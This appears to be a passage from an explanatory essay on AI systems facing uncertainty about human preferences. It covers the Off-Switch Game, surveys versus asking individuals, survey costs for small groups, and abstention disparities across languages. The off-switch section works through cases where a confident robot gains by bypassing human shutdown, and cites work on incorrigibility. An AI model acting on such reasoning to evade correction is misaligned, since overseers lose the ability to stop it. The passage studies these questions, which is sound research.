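Uncertainty about human preferences also affects whether a machine has a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human but which does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action is harmful, and switching off is worth 0.

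If the human knows U and always decides correctly, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\bigr\}$$

The first term is the gain from waiting rather than switching off, and the second is the gain from waiting rather than acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable the switch. If it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being harmful, waiting has a strictly higher expected value than either alternative.

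Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the human always decides correctly whether to allow it. A robot that is 60% sure the action is good gains 4 on average by waiting for the human's decision, and one that is 95% sure gains 0.5. Asking a question in the clinic example has the same values, because waiting for this human is equivalent to asking a question and getting a perfect answer. If waiting also reduces the value of the outcome by 1, the robot that is 95% sure will not wait.

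The result changes if the human makes the wrong decision, say, 20% of the time. The robot that is 60% sure still gains 2 by waiting, but the one that is 95% sure loses 1.5, so by its own estimate it would do better to bypass the human. That can be the right choice, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool turn it off. But if the robot that is 95% sure is right only 60% of the time, bypassing the human removes a valuable check.

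In the paper's simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but an underconfident one achieves little, and one that is as uncertain as possible cannot choose useful actions at all.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalizes the result to cover any pattern of beliefs and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty is not always enough, because programming errors in the machine's model of human values can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. An assistant whose model left out the possibility that patients want to hear bad news might likewise treat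 their objections as noise.

In the game, the human knows what is at stake because the interests are their own. That may not be true when a model is judging a group's values. A supervisor in another country may know no more about Tamil patients than the model does, and may have read the same remarks about family custom. Deferring to such a supervisor gives people control over the machine but adds no information about the patients.

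### Asking a person or surveying a group

When a decision affects only one person, who is present, understands the question and feels free to answer, asking is usually better than relying on an estimate of what their group thinks. Suppose a perfect survey shows that 60% of patients want to hear their diagnosis first. Telling every patient first would be wrong for 40% of them, with an average loss of 4 units per patient. Asking would get every case right, with a loss of 1 unit per patient. More survey data would not improve this decision, but asking each patient would be as useful as before the survey.

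But a system needs some estimate to decide whether to ask. If good surveys show that 97% of a group agree on something, a question that causes a loss of 1 prevents an expected loss of only 0.3, so asking everyone would waste their time. A system should ask more questions of people from groups it knows less about, but this puts the burden on people whom researchers have already neglected. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), which is about chatbots that assume one country's rules when users haven't said where they live, raises a similar concern. It recommends asking for the missing context or giving a short answer that states its scope, while taking care not to shift work onto the users who most need help.

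Sometimes asking people whether they want to know something reveals it to them. A patient who is asked "Would you want to know if it were cancer?" just after a biopsy will suspect that it is. The clinic can avoid this by asking everyone when they register, before there is any result. But wording that question acceptably requires already knowing how people in the region feel about discussing serious illness.

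The person using the system may not be the person affected. A son may book a parent's appointment, or an official may ask an assistant to draft a policy for a district. In the Sri Lankan interviews, relatives often disagreed with patients about disclosure, so a system that asks the son could easily get the wrong answer.

Other decisions affect many people at once, such as the text of a leaflet, the default settings of an app or the advice a model learns to give in training. No single member of a group can answer for everyone affected, so these decisions need a survey. Choosing the respondents and questions well can keep it small.

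Answers to individual questions can gradually add up to such a survey. If patients agree, the clinic can record the answers they give at registration and use them to learn about future patients. People who reach the clinic may differ from those who don't, so the clinic would still need a random sample to describe the whole district.

### Why small populations lose out

A survey's cost depends mostly on the number of interviews, and the number needed for a given precision hardly depends on the size of the population. About 400 random interviews give a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points, whether the group has 50 thousand members or 50 million. At $50 per interview, the survey costs $20,000, which is 40 cents per member of the smaller group and 0.04 cents per member of the larger one.

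If a survey would help each member of either group equally, surveying the larger group produces a thousand times the total benefit. Anyone who ranks surveys by total benefit per dollar will choose the larger group, even if each member of the smaller one would gain a hundred times as much.

Suppose a health service has to choose one version of a message for everyone in a group, and each person who would have preferred the other version loses 10. The service's best guess is that 60% of the group prefer version A, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each interview costs 20. The table gives the expected gain from a survey (the value of information), minus the survey's cost, for groups of three sizes.

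| Interviews | Gain per member | Net gain, 5,000 people | Net gain, 50,000 people | Net gain, 50 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 740 | 9,200 | 9.4 million |
| 40 | 0.35 | 950 | 16,700 | 17.5 million |
| 400 | 0.44 | −5,800 | 14,000 | 22 million |

A group too small to justify a standard survey may still justify a smaller one. For the group of 5,000, a standard survey of 400 people costs more than it is worth, but 40 interviews provide about four fifths of the benefit at a tenth of the cost. The first few answers are the most valuable because they are the most likely to show that the guess was on the wrong side of 50%.

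The calculation also gives a reason not to survey the same large populations repeatedly. Once a survey of the 50 million has confirmed that about 60% prefer version A, a second one has almost no chance of changing the decision, so it is worth less than the cost of a single interview. Surveying the 50,000 people nobody has asked is a much better use of the money. However, a second survey of a large population could still be worth about 7 million if that population is split almost exactly in half.

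In practice, totals will still tend to favour large groups, because each new topic starts with no data on anyone. A planner who thinks small groups deserve decisions of similar quality has to add that as a separate aim, for example by guaranteeing every group a minimum number of interviews before any group gets a second survey. The figures above also understate the relative cost of surveying small groups, because they assume the same price per interview everywhere. Translation, travel and training cost about the same for 40 interviews as for 400, so they add more to the cost of each interview in a small survey.

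### Reversible defaults, local decisions and abstention

When a system can't ask and nobody has done a survey, it can choose the action that is easiest to undo. For the clinic, that could mean telling nobody the diagnosis until a nurse has spoken to the patient alone and asked who else should hear it. The clinic can do this without knowing whether most patients want to be told. It takes staff time and may delay treatment, and a default meant to be temporary can last for years if nobody is assigned to review it. The clinic should decide in advance when to review it, for instance after the first 40 patients have answered.

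Another option is to let someone local decide. If a nurse who knows the community is right about patients' wishes 80% of the time and the model is right 60% of the time, leaving the choice to the nurse cuts the expected loss from 4 to 2, before counting the nurse's time. Because living nearby does not guarantee that accuracy, the clinic could test both the nurse and the model by having each predict what the same 20 patients will say and then asking the patients.

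The system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. This prevents some errors, but the groups the system abstains on most get worse service unless the human help is equally good and quick. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that withholding uncertain predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups even while average accuracy improves. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can worsen existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

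In Grimbly's study, models held to their English error rate could answer only 7.6% of exam questions in African languages. *XDecideBench* (2026) set confidence thresholds on English data so that about 5% of accepted decisions would be wrong, then applied them to other languages. On one task, a model accepted 46.8% of its decisions in English but only 10.8% in Swahili. On another task, the models accepted too many wrong decisions. One model's error rate averaged 22% in languages with little web text. Depending on the task, a threshold set on English data can deny speakers of other languages service or give them unreliable service.

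Giving each language its own confidence threshold controls the error rate, but the system still handles a larger share of requests in some languages than in others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested this in an exploratory analysis, again with a 5% error rate. The system could handle 80% of English requests, 14 percentage points more than in the average language.

Abstention can also distort research. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had language models infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku labelled only half of the voters, and 89% of those labels were correct. It answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Partly for that reason, its labels overstated the 4.3-year average age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years. A researcher who asked a model about the values of many groups and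 dropped those it declined to describe could get a similarly skewed picture.

Anyone who runs a system that can abstain should report how often it abstains for each group and how long people then wait for an answer. If a clinic's system passes one in ten English cases to a person but nine in ten Tamil cases, the clinic needs Tamil-speaking staff to handle the latter. Without those staff, the patients least represented in the training data will get no answer.
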